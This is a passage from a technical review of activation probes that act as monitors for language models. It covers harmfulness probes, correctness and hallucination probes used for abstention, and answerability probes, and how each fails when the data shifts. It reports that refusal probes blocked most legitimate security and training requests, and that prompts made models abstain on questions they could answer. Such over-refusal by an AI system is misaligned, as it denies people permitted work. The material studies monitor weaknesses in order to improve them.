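These errors were measured at a fixed threshold, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of them. In at least one case, though, moving it would not have helped much. A probe for Gemma-3-27B caught no HarmBench prompts while flagging 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, so any threshold low enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would have flagged at least 10% of Dolly. Grammar may be part of the reason these probes fail. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely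 of instructions, so a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could have learned that questions are harmful and instructions are not.

Wang and colleagues ran four controls to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects harm, although this control can't show that the probes use the same words as the naive Bayes classifier.

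The second control used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these prompts. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of them, so harmful content was not necessary to trigger a flag.

The third control kept the new, harmless content but had GPT-4o rephrase it. Most of the false alarms disappeared, as the table shows for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data. The alarms should have remained if the substituted content had caused them.

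| Harmless rewrites wrongly flagged | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, content replaced | 75.6% | 79.4% | 73.6% |
| AdvBench, content replaced and rephrased | 17.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench, content replaced | 75.5% | 79.0% | 63.5% |
| HarmBench, content replaced and rephrased | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns, but the experiment allows another explanation. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words. The results could be strange (one example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes"), and rephrasing may have removed the strangeness along with the pattern. It would also have been useful to test whether the probes still caught the harmful originals after rephrasing.

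The fourth control used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process", that contain dangerous-sounding words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these, so they respond to individual trigger words as well as sentence patterns.

Changing the probe or the model did not solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all caught less than half of AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network misclassified most of the prompts with replaced content, as the support vector machine had. Probes on base models, which had no instruction or safety training, gave results similar to those on the chat models.

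Other experiments suggest that probes can learn more than wording. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt and fitted a direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The direction separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with an average AUROC of about 0.96 across twelve small models. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resemble each other more than either resembles ForbiddenQuestions, which may explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly by comparing their probes with a classifier based on word frequencies. On prompts from an outside source, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, while the classifier reached 0.607.

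### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A probe that relies on topic should struggle to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs of such requests, using language models to draft them and reviewing each pair by hand. The two requests in a pair have the same subject and similar phrasing, but one asks for help with something harmful and the other with legitimate work, such as research, moderation or defence.

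Schwarz fitted a mean-difference direction for each of five models on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, much as Llorente-Saguer had, and set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of a second AdvBench sample. The table shows the results on the main set of 70 pairs. "Ordinary test data" means the remaining AdvBench prompts and the harmless part of XSTest.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
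|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary test data | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| AUROC, matched pairs | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.812 | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Harmful requests caught | 100% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 99% | 99% | 81% | 97% | 69% |
| Average of the two error rates after resetting the threshold | 33% | 33% | 23% | 29% | 23% |

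The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair above the legitimate one, yet at the original threshold they blocked most of the legitimate requests. To see how both can be true, suppose a security analyst asks how a malicious program hides on a company's computers, so that the incident-response team can remove it. Someone else asks how to install the same program on those computers without being noticed. The requests share most of their vocabulary, and a probe might give the analyst 11 and the attacker 12 (all scores here are invented). In a second pair, a trainer who wants to teach staff to recognise phishing emails gets 8, and someone who wants to write one gets 9. The probe has ordered both pairs correctly, but no single threshold gets all four requests right, because any threshold low enough to block the request to write a phishing email also blocks the security analyst.

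More generally, suppose that each score has a part t that depends on the topic, and that harmful requests get an extra amount a:

s(legitimate) = t  and  s(harmful) = t + a

Within a pair, t cancels out and the harmful request always wins. A threshold has to work across pairs, where t varies. If t follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(a / (σ√2))  and  lowest average error = Φ(−a / 2σ)

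If the AUROC is 0.701, then a is about 0.75σ and even the best threshold has an average error of 35%. For an AUROC of 0.860, a is about 1.5σ and the error is 22%. Schwarz measured errors of 33% and 23% for the corresponding models. This simple account therefore fits well, although real scores have other sources of variation and the probes sometimes got the order within a pair wrong.

Shuffling the pairs gives further evidence that topic contributes to the score. The Llama probe ranked harmful requests above the legitimate requests they were paired with 83% of the time, but above randomly chosen legitimate requests from the same broad category only 71% of the time. The difference was clear for four of the five models and borderline for Qwen 2.5 32B.

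The same probes and thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest. Many XSTest prompts use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, whereas Schwarz's legitimate requests are about dangerous material. A developer who tested only on XSTest would not have anticipated the problem with the malware analyst. Wang and colleagues found much higher rates on XSTest, from 40% to 80%. The two studies differ in the layer, the way they combine tokens, the type of probe and the threshold, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

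The heavy false blocking depends partly on the choice of probe. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a kernel support vector machine and a small neural network on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. At thresholds set by the same rule, these probes blocked 0% to 21% of the legitimate requests but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked the requests better than the mean-difference direction on all five models, but its AUROC of 0.799 to 0.893 was still far below its score on ordinary data.

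Results were similar on Schwarz's three other sets, which total 380 pairs. The original probes blocked 47% to 100% of the legitimate requests. Under criteria fixed before the evaluation, three of the five models clearly showed the full pattern of failure and two gave mixed evidence. Two of the five were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, and there were clear and mixed results among both the altered and the unaltered models. Because the pairs are synthetic, they don't measure how often real users would run into the problem. A second judge, a language model, gave the same label in 94% of cases, and leaving out the disputed pairs changed the AUROC by at most 0.023. Support for the matching was weaker, as the judge rated the phrasing comparable in only 72% of its assessments.

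### What the prompt leaves out

Schwarz treats the correct decision as depending on the text, the user's intent and the context, which includes the user's role, the target and whether the user has permission. A probe gets information about intent and context only from the text.

Suppose the incident responder and an intruder both type "How does this program stay hidden after a restart?" If the preceding conversation is also the same, the model computes the same activations for both, so any probe gives them the same score. If nine in ten people who send this text have permission to work on the machine, answering also helps the tenth, and refusing turns away the other nine. More training data can't change this. The responder could add "I am authorised to investigate this machine", but so could the intruder. Schwarz suggests using verified information about roles, ownership and permissions alongside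 the probe's score.

But missing context does not explain the errors on the matched pairs. The two texts in each pair differ, and Schwarz labelled each text by the action it requests, so a good enough reader could tell them apart from the text alone.

### Activations, training data or the linear form?

The probes' linear form seems the least likely cause of these failures. The nonlinear classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did no better than logistic regression on the matched pairs. When Schwarz trained logistic regression on the pairs themselves in three of the models, it reached an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, with an average error of 4% to 9%. The nonlinear classifiers did not improve on this overall.

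That result also suggests that the activations contain the distinction. The probes trained on the 70 pairs kept an AUROC of at least 0.93 on two of the other sets. But classifiers that counted words or short strings of characters reached about 0.95 when Schwarz trained them on the same 70 pairs, and adding the activation probe's predictions to those of a text classifier brought no measurable gain. The pairs evidently contain their own verbal cues, so a probe trained on them may partly rely on those cues instead of the earlier shortcuts.

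Other kinds of test give stronger evidence about the models. Wang and colleagues asked three models whether each prompt was malicious, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts that the probes had missed. But a model may compute the answer only when asked, so the activations on the prompt alone may not contain it. Zhao and colleagues altered the activations. Pushing them along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. This suggests that models represent harmfulness and use that representation, at least for fairly clear cases.

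The training data is the best-supported explanation. Text classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on Schwarz's ordinary test data, but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, close to chance. Word counts were nearly enough to solve the original task, so a probe could succeed on it without learning to distinguish an analyst from an attacker. The activation probes fell less than the text classifiers, which again suggests that the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary.

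Broader training data can help even if it includes none of the test pairs. Schwarz collected 3,008 training requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used them to fit a whitened direction:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which requests vary a lot regardless of harm, which probably include topic. The new direction ranked the harmful request higher in all 70 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold set on the collection's validation requests, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, it blocked only 5% to 14% of legitimate requests but also caught fewer harmful ones, 81% to 91%. Schwarz chose this method for the threshold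 test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the results probably overstate its performance. The prompt format and the way of combining tokens also changed along with the data.

The way a probe combines tokens can create a shortcut even when the training data is good. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that monitor a conversation as the model writes. Earlier versions raised false alarms on harmless biology even though their training data included plenty of it. The paper attributes this partly to the scoring, which gives most weight to the few highest-scoring passages, so a few technical terms can outweigh a harmless context.

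They trained the probes to score a conversation by averaging over its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, with a penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, this raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. They set the threshold using the harmless test examples, so the result does not show that a threshold would transfer. On chemistry data, probes worked better on the output of each layer's feed-forward block than on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Even the improved probes did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the suspicious vocabulary is spread throughout the text and averaging over more of it doesn't help.

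## Can a probe that predicts wrong answers be trusted on new subjects?

A probe that predicts wrong answers can keep working when the new questions resemble the old ones, as when a probe trained on school mathematics is tested on competition mathematics. After larger changes, its ability to rank answers has often fallen close to chance. These probes learn in large part which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, and that may not apply to a new subject. Even a probe that still ranks answers well may need a new threshold, and few studies have checked whether it does.

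### From graded answers to an abstention rule

A correctness probe learns from graded answers. A hallucination probe uses a narrower label, such as whether the answer contains invented facts or statements that a supplied document doesn't support. Adding a threshold turns either probe into an abstention rule.

In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues used a probe that reads the activations of all layers at the end of the answer. They withheld answers using the threshold that gave the best F1 score on validation questions. Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, answered 34% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly. Using the probe, the system withheld 63% of the model's answers, and 68% of the answers it still gave were correct. But it also withheld a quarter of the correct answers.

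A probe can instead score the question before the model starts writing, which saves computation but gives the probe less to go on. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply a small neural network at every token of the answer. In training, every position in a finished answer gets the same label, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The network therefore learns to estimate

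V_t = P(final answer correct | prompt and first t tokens of the answer)

The system abstains the first time V_t falls below r, which is the value of abstaining on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If passing the question to a person is worth 0.3, the system should stop once the chance of success drops below 30%. With abstention rate α and accuracy S among the answers it gives, the average reward is

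J = α·r + (1 − α)·S

Phi-3-mini solved 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the remaining ones were correct, compared with 34% for the best rule that chose whether to withhold at a fixed point in the answer.

In these tests, Davidov and colleagues chose the threshold to produce a given abstention rate, so the accuracy depended only on the ranking. But an abstention rate that suits one subject can be far too low for another. Phi-3-mini solved 87% of the school problems in GSM8K, and withholding 10% of its answers raised the accuracy to 92%. On OlympiadBench, even if a perfect probe withheld 10% of answers, at most 0.16/0.9, or 18%, of the rest would be correct. To keep its error rate steady, a system has to abstain far more often on the harder subject. A fixed threshold on V_t would do this automatically only if the probabilities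 were accurate on both subjects.

### Probes that recognise the task

The clearest negative evidence involves RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise articles or turn structured data into text, and human annotators mark hallucinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer, regardless of content, therefore has an AUROC of 0.712.

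ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention patterns and other internal measurements, scored only slightly higher, at 0.733 for one version and 0.746 for the other. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested the first version on each task separately, its AUROC was 0.395 on data-to-text, 0.636 on question answering and 0.577 on summarisation. A linear probe could recognise the data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because the JSON data in them is distinctive. A detector with access to activations can therefore easily learn to recognise the task instead of detecting errors.

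Logistic regression did a little better than ReDeEP, with an AUROC of 0.795 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, its AUROC was 0.514, and no other method exceeded 0.56.

Logistic regression probes also reached an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.56 when transferred between the tasks in RAGTruth. These results are weaker evidence, because the same probes reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they were trained on. Dubanowska and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on all three tasks combined, which favours layers that reveal the task. The experiment therefore shows that weak probes don't transfer, but not whether stronger ones would.

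The thresholds also failed. SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes activations as input, flagged nearly every SQuAD answer as a hallucination when trained on all of RAGTruth. When trained on only the question-answering part, it caught 0.5% of the hallucinations.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had reported a similar failure earlier, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of held-out answers correctly, but only 54% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

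Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on types of task that were absent from the training data. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of data mattered more than the quantity, which agrees with Schwarz's results for refusal probes.

It is less clear how much this helps with abstention. Many of the wrong answers came from GPT models or from the incorrect options in multiple-choice tests, so the probe may have learned to recognise plausible falsehoods rather than the model's own mistakes. The probe also used a cut-off score of zero on every dataset. Some of the lost accuracy could come from a misplaced cut-off, which can't be told apart from poor ranking by accuracy alone.

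### Where transfer has worked

The largest successful change of subject was from facts to mathematics. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They labeled these items by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each one. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. Although the labels covered only factual details, the probes also detected incorrect answers to mathematics problems. Perhaps the activations carry a sign of uncertainty common to both subjects.

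The length of the training answers also mattered. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

Errors in the labels limit how well such a probe can be calibrated. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Suppose the same rates hold for model answers, and 10% of some group of items are really wrong. The share labelled as hallucinated would be

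0.806 × 10% + 0.158 × 90% ≈ 22%

A probe that matched these labels perfectly would therefore overstate the risk by 12 percentage points, and an ECE computed from the same labels would not reveal this error.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, also report successful transfer, but to text written by a different model. Their probes read a smaller open model's activations as it processes that text. This is useful when the activations of the model that wrote the text are unavailable, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on history would work on medicine.

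Davidov and colleagues tested a smaller change of subject by training a probe on school problems (GSM8K) and testing it on competition problems (OlympiadBench), and vice versa. The probe trained on school problems did almost as well on competition problems as one trained on them. The probe trained on competition problems lost slightly more performance when transferred, but both transferred probes still beat every rule that decided at a fixed point. Both datasets contain mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, so they probably differ mainly in difficulty.

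Davidov and colleagues also report that the abstention rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its target on average. But they tested this by splitting a single test set into random halves, so the subject didn't change. The rate could miss its target by much more if the threshold were set on one dataset and used on another. The rule uses the lowest score in the whole answer, so in longer solutions the score has more chances to fall below the threshold, even if the probe is equally accurate at each token.

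The outcome can also depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) transferred correctness probes between three sets of factual questions without refitting, and measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common class. Probes on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of this margin, but the margins for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed. A possible reason is that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, while the reports on the other two models describe no such step.

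| Training data | Test data | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Eight datasets from other tasks | Accuracy fell from 82% to 54% | Ranking and threshold |
| RAGTruth | SQuAD | AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514 | Ranking |
| Invented names, dates and citations | Mathematics problems | Still detected wrong answers | Ranking |
| GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Nearly matched a probe trained on OlympiadBench | Mostly ranking |
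| One set of factual questions | Another set of factual questions | Llama kept 81% of its margin, Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs | Ranking and threshold |

The distance between subjects doesn't fully explain these results. Transfer between factual questions and mathematics worked, but transfer between two sets of factual questions, which seem closer together, failed for two of three models. The studies also differed in the type of label, the size of the model and the variety of the training data.

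### Code in new languages and on new benchmarks

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, varied the subject in a more controlled way. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. One set of probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests, and another predicted whether the model's judgment was right. They compared the probes with the model's confidence, which here means the probability it gave to its "Yes" or "No".

 

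The new-language tests used the same type of competition problem in Python, C++ and Java, and no problem appeared in both the training and test data. The new-benchmark tests moved between LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles and BigCodeBench's practical tasks, which use software libraries. The table gives AUROCs.

| | Same language | New language | BigCodeBench, fitted there | BigCodeBench, fitted on LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, fitted there | LiveCodeBench, fitted on BigCodeBench |
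|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, program, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.844 | 0.697 |
| Qwen, program, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Qwen, verdict, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.699 | 0.516 |
| Qwen, verdict, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| gpt-oss, program, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.793 | 0.690 |
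| gpt-oss, program, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| gpt-oss, verdict, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.829 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, verdict, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.597 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.544 |

In a familiar programming language, the probes were clearly better than confidence at predicting whether a program works, but they lost most or all of that lead in a new language. Confidence performed about equally well in both, since it has almost nothing to fit to the training data. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that more training on labelled data often improves a hallucination detector's results on familiar data but makes it transfer less well to new data.

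Most of the drop from 0.844 on LiveCodeBench to 0.656 on BigCodeBench came from the harder benchmark rather than from failed transfer, since even a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688. The verdict probes, by contrast, fell to about chance whenever the benchmark changed.

Campos and colleagues also restricted the probe to six dimensions of the activation that control the model's verdict. They found these dimensions by copying part of the activation from one prompt to another and checking that the verdict changed to match. The restriction raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.728 for Qwen's verdicts in a new language. It did not consistently help for gpt-oss, for predicting whether programs work, or across benchmarks.

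Most of the probes' success came from recognising hard problems. In new languages, the AUROC for telling working programs from faulty ones written for the same problem was 0.58 to 0.64 for every method and both models. Across problems in familiar languages, a probe on Qwen's activations from before it wrote any code reached 0.891, slightly above the 0.886 of a probe with access to the program. Such a probe can help a developer decide which problems need testing, but it can't choose the best of ten solutions to one problem. RAGTruth's pooled AUROC had the same weakness, except that the differences were between tasks rather than problems.

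### Probes and entropy

Another signal that needs little or no training is the entropy of the first answer token,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. It is high when several first tokens are about equally likely. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared it with a probe on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. Three models gave their most likely answer to each question and five randomly sampled ones.

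The probe was better than entropy at predicting whether any of the six answers was correct. This held for all three models when abstentions were included, and for two of them when only wrong answers were counted. But the probe was no better than entropy at separating uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of the five samples, from confident errors, which it repeated in at least four. This is as expected, since entropy directly measures how spread out the model's answers are.

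Confident errors are harder to catch than uncertain ones. The probe flagged them 21 to 32 percentage points less often, and entropy tends to miss them because it is low when the model is confident. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) calls the result a risk floor. If some of the lowest-entropy answers are wrong, a stricter threshold eventually stops reducing the error rate. Adding a correctness probe lowered the floor. Across three question-answering benchmarks and four model families, the combination also brought the realised error rate closer to its target. This supports using both signals, but the paper compared scoring methods and did not compare old subjects with new ones.

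### When "I don't know" comes from the prompt

Some of the labels used for these probes depend on how the researchers phrased the question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems to mark as true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described its "Cerulean" answer as a placeholder for uncertainty.

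When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, about 66% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models could answer but declined to. The result only partly supports this, because guessing would give 50%. A model that knew the answers to 32% of these problems and guessed the rest would get 66% right, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

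A probe's labels depend on the prompt if a researcher counts abstentions as "the model doesn't know". In the PopQA experiment, which allowed "I don't know" as an answer, abstentions without any correct answer made up 68% to 92% of the examples that the probe had to flag. The probe may therefore have learned mostly to predict when the model would abstain. If a developer removes the "I don't know" option from the prompt, the same question can get a different label, which is concept shift.

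Separating abstentions from wrong answers helps. In Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B, a probe beat the best classifier that used only question features by 7.4 percentage points at telling abstentions from wrong answers, but by about 3 points or less at predicting correct answers. The abstentions also followed a pattern in the questions. All 147 were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. Researchers can also collect labels with the prompt the product will use, and repeat some questions without the option to abstain.

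### Error rates and probabilities on new data

Few studies appear to test a correctness probe on a new subject and report its ECE or its error rate at an unchanged threshold. One example is the work on medical probes by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, in which the probes stayed poorly calibrated even after Platt scaling. Campos and colleagues report only AUROC, which measures neither calibration nor the error rate at a fixed threshold. AUROC and ECE ranked detectors differently in *HalluScan* (2026), which compared six hallucination detectors that use the model's outputs. The detector with the best ECE, 0.083, came fourth by AUROC, and the one with the second-best AUROC had an ECE of 0.372.

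*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe's scores to train a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, then measures the expected calibration error (ECE) on new domains. The ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 for a Qwen model and from 0.634 to 0.140 for a Ministral model. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve from scores to probabilities, was competitive with this method on the original domain but had more than twice the ECE on new ones.

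A further experiment tested the probe's ranking and its values separately. Using only the values halved the ECE on familiar data, from 0.096 to 0.047, but left it at about 0.23 on new data. Using only the ranking reduced the ECE on new data to 0.145. So better ranking can improve calibration on a new subject more than another adjustment fitted to the old one. These figures describe the model's stated confidence after training, not the probe's own scores. Even the best of them is about twice the usual limit of 0.05.

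A change in how often the model is wrong, called prior shift, can also make the probabilities inaccurate. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that detectors fine-tuned on one dataset tended to predict that dataset's hallucination rate everywhere, so they predicted too few hallucinations on some new datasets and too many on others. These detectors use text rather than activations, but a probe trained at one error rate has the same problem.

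The code experiments give an idea of the size of the effect. About 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed their tests on LiveCodeBench and 46% did on BigCodeBench, so the odds of success were almost five times lower on BigCodeBench. If nothing else changed, a score that meant a 50% chance of success on LiveCodeBench would mean 17% on BigCodeBench. A system that accepted every program above that score would then accept some BigCodeBench programs with little more than a 17% chance of passing.

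## Can a probe tell when the model should ask a clarifying question?

A probe can often detect that a single question is unanswerable, provided its training questions were unanswerable for the same reason. The same probe fails when a user reveals the information piece by piece in a conversation. Retraining on conversations largely fixes this, but a classifier that only counts words then does about as well. Even when a probe identifies good moments to ask, asking has not reliably improved the final answers.

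### When asking the user helps

Of the three reasons described earlier why a question may be unanswerable, only missing information in the question itself usually calls for a clarifying question, because the user can probably supply it. For example, somebody who wants to know how much a muffin sale will raise can say what each muffin costs. But if a passage about English architecture doesn't mention what followed Early Gothic, the user probably doesn't know either, and the model would do better to look for another text. A clarifying question also wouldn't help when nobody can answer the original question, as in Kamiński and colleagues' example, "Did we invent math or discover it?"

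Even when the user has the missing information, a question may not be necessary. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) studies mathematics problems with a missing premise, and also rates an answer in terms of the unknown quantity, such as "54 times the price", above a plain refusal. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) points out that each question takes the user's time, so a model should ask only if the reply could change its decision. If every jacket in a room is a medium, the model can answer "What size is that jacket?" without asking which one the user means. A probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions therefore predicts something broader than the need to ask.

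Models rarely ask clarifying questions without prompting, as described earlier, and Su and Cardie found that adding retrieved passages to the prompt made them ask even less often. A passage can answer one reading of an ambiguous question without showing which reading the user meant. Their evidence that models recognise ambiguity should also be discounted somewhat, because most of the models were distinctly worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones and may simply have tended to call questions ambiguous.

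### Detecting a gap in a single question

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) trained an early set of answerability probes on questions paired with passages. With 800 training examples per dataset, the probes had F1 scores above 75% on all three datasets. Their scores fell on datasets they had not seen, but stayed well above those of a classifier that used only the model's input layer. Removing the linear trace of answerability from one model's activations lowered the model's own F1 score for declining unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model had been using that information.

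How well such a probe transfers depends on its type. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, compared logistic regression with a mean-difference direction on four passage datasets. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by 30.2% for logistic regression and by 7.4% for the mean-difference direction. The direction still separated the two classes, but the best threshold varied between datasets. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples from the new dataset brought performance to within 2.6% of that of a direction fitted on that dataset. About a quarter of the errors they checked by hand were due to wrong labels.

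Other dataset changes reduced probe performance more. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained a probe on SQuAD passages and got 85–90% accuracy on similar ones. The probe also detected equations with undefined variables at one layer, but did considerably worse at an earlier layer. It did badly on questions about a named person's age, which require the model to distinguish people it has learned about from people it hasn't. In some cases, probes trained on a set of yes/no questions instead transferred considerably worse.

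The probes in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91–97% accuracy, and versions using only one to three coordinates of the activation were nearly as accurate. But the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as a country, so a probe could tell them apart by length or the presence of a place name. The signal levelled off before the fifth layer, which is consistent with a simple cue like these. The small probes wrongly flagged between 1.5% and 11% of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions as ambiguous.

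### Transfer between reasons

Kamiński and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, with two datasets for each reason. SUM and UMWP contain mathematics problems, some with missing or faulty information. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions about passages. SelfAware and KUQ contain "known unknowns", questions that nobody can answer. Each dataset has about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. The probes were logistic regressions on activations at the last token of the prompt, in six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

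| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, average | 0.94–0.98 |
| One mathematics set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between mathematics and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transferred in every model when the reason stayed the same. On these datasets, they also beat word-counting classifiers by a wide margin. In SUM and MuSiQue, the answerable and unanswerable versions of an item differ so little that word counts did no better than guessing.

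Transfer between reasons depended heavily on the layer. When the researchers chose each model's layer using four of the datasets, the AUROC between mathematics and SQuAD was at least 0.66. When they used all six, the best layer changed in three models and the lowest AUROC dropped to 0.38.

### Do models represent known unknowns separately?

The poor transfer from SelfAware to mathematics suggests that models represent questions whose answers nobody knows differently from questions with missing information, but the probe could instead have learned to recognise quiz questions, which would not help with mathematics. In the known-unknown datasets, the answerable questions come from factual quizzes, so the two classes differ in source and style, as with AdvBench and Alpaca. A word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on each dataset and 0.89–0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other.

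To remove this cue, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each activation from the words in the question, subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. These probes still detected known unknowns, with an AUROC of 0.81–0.92. In three models, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose from about 0.5 to 0.77–0.80, so vocabulary had apparently masked a signal common to both datasets. In the other three models, it rose only to 0.53–0.63.

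The geometry is just as unclear. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction for each reason. In all six models, the angle between the known-unknown direction and the plane of the mathematics and passage directions was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the angle between those two directions. After whitening (rescaling by covariance), the first angle was clearly larger in none of the models, and the second was clearly larger in three. Replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue reversed the unwhitened result in both Gemma models.

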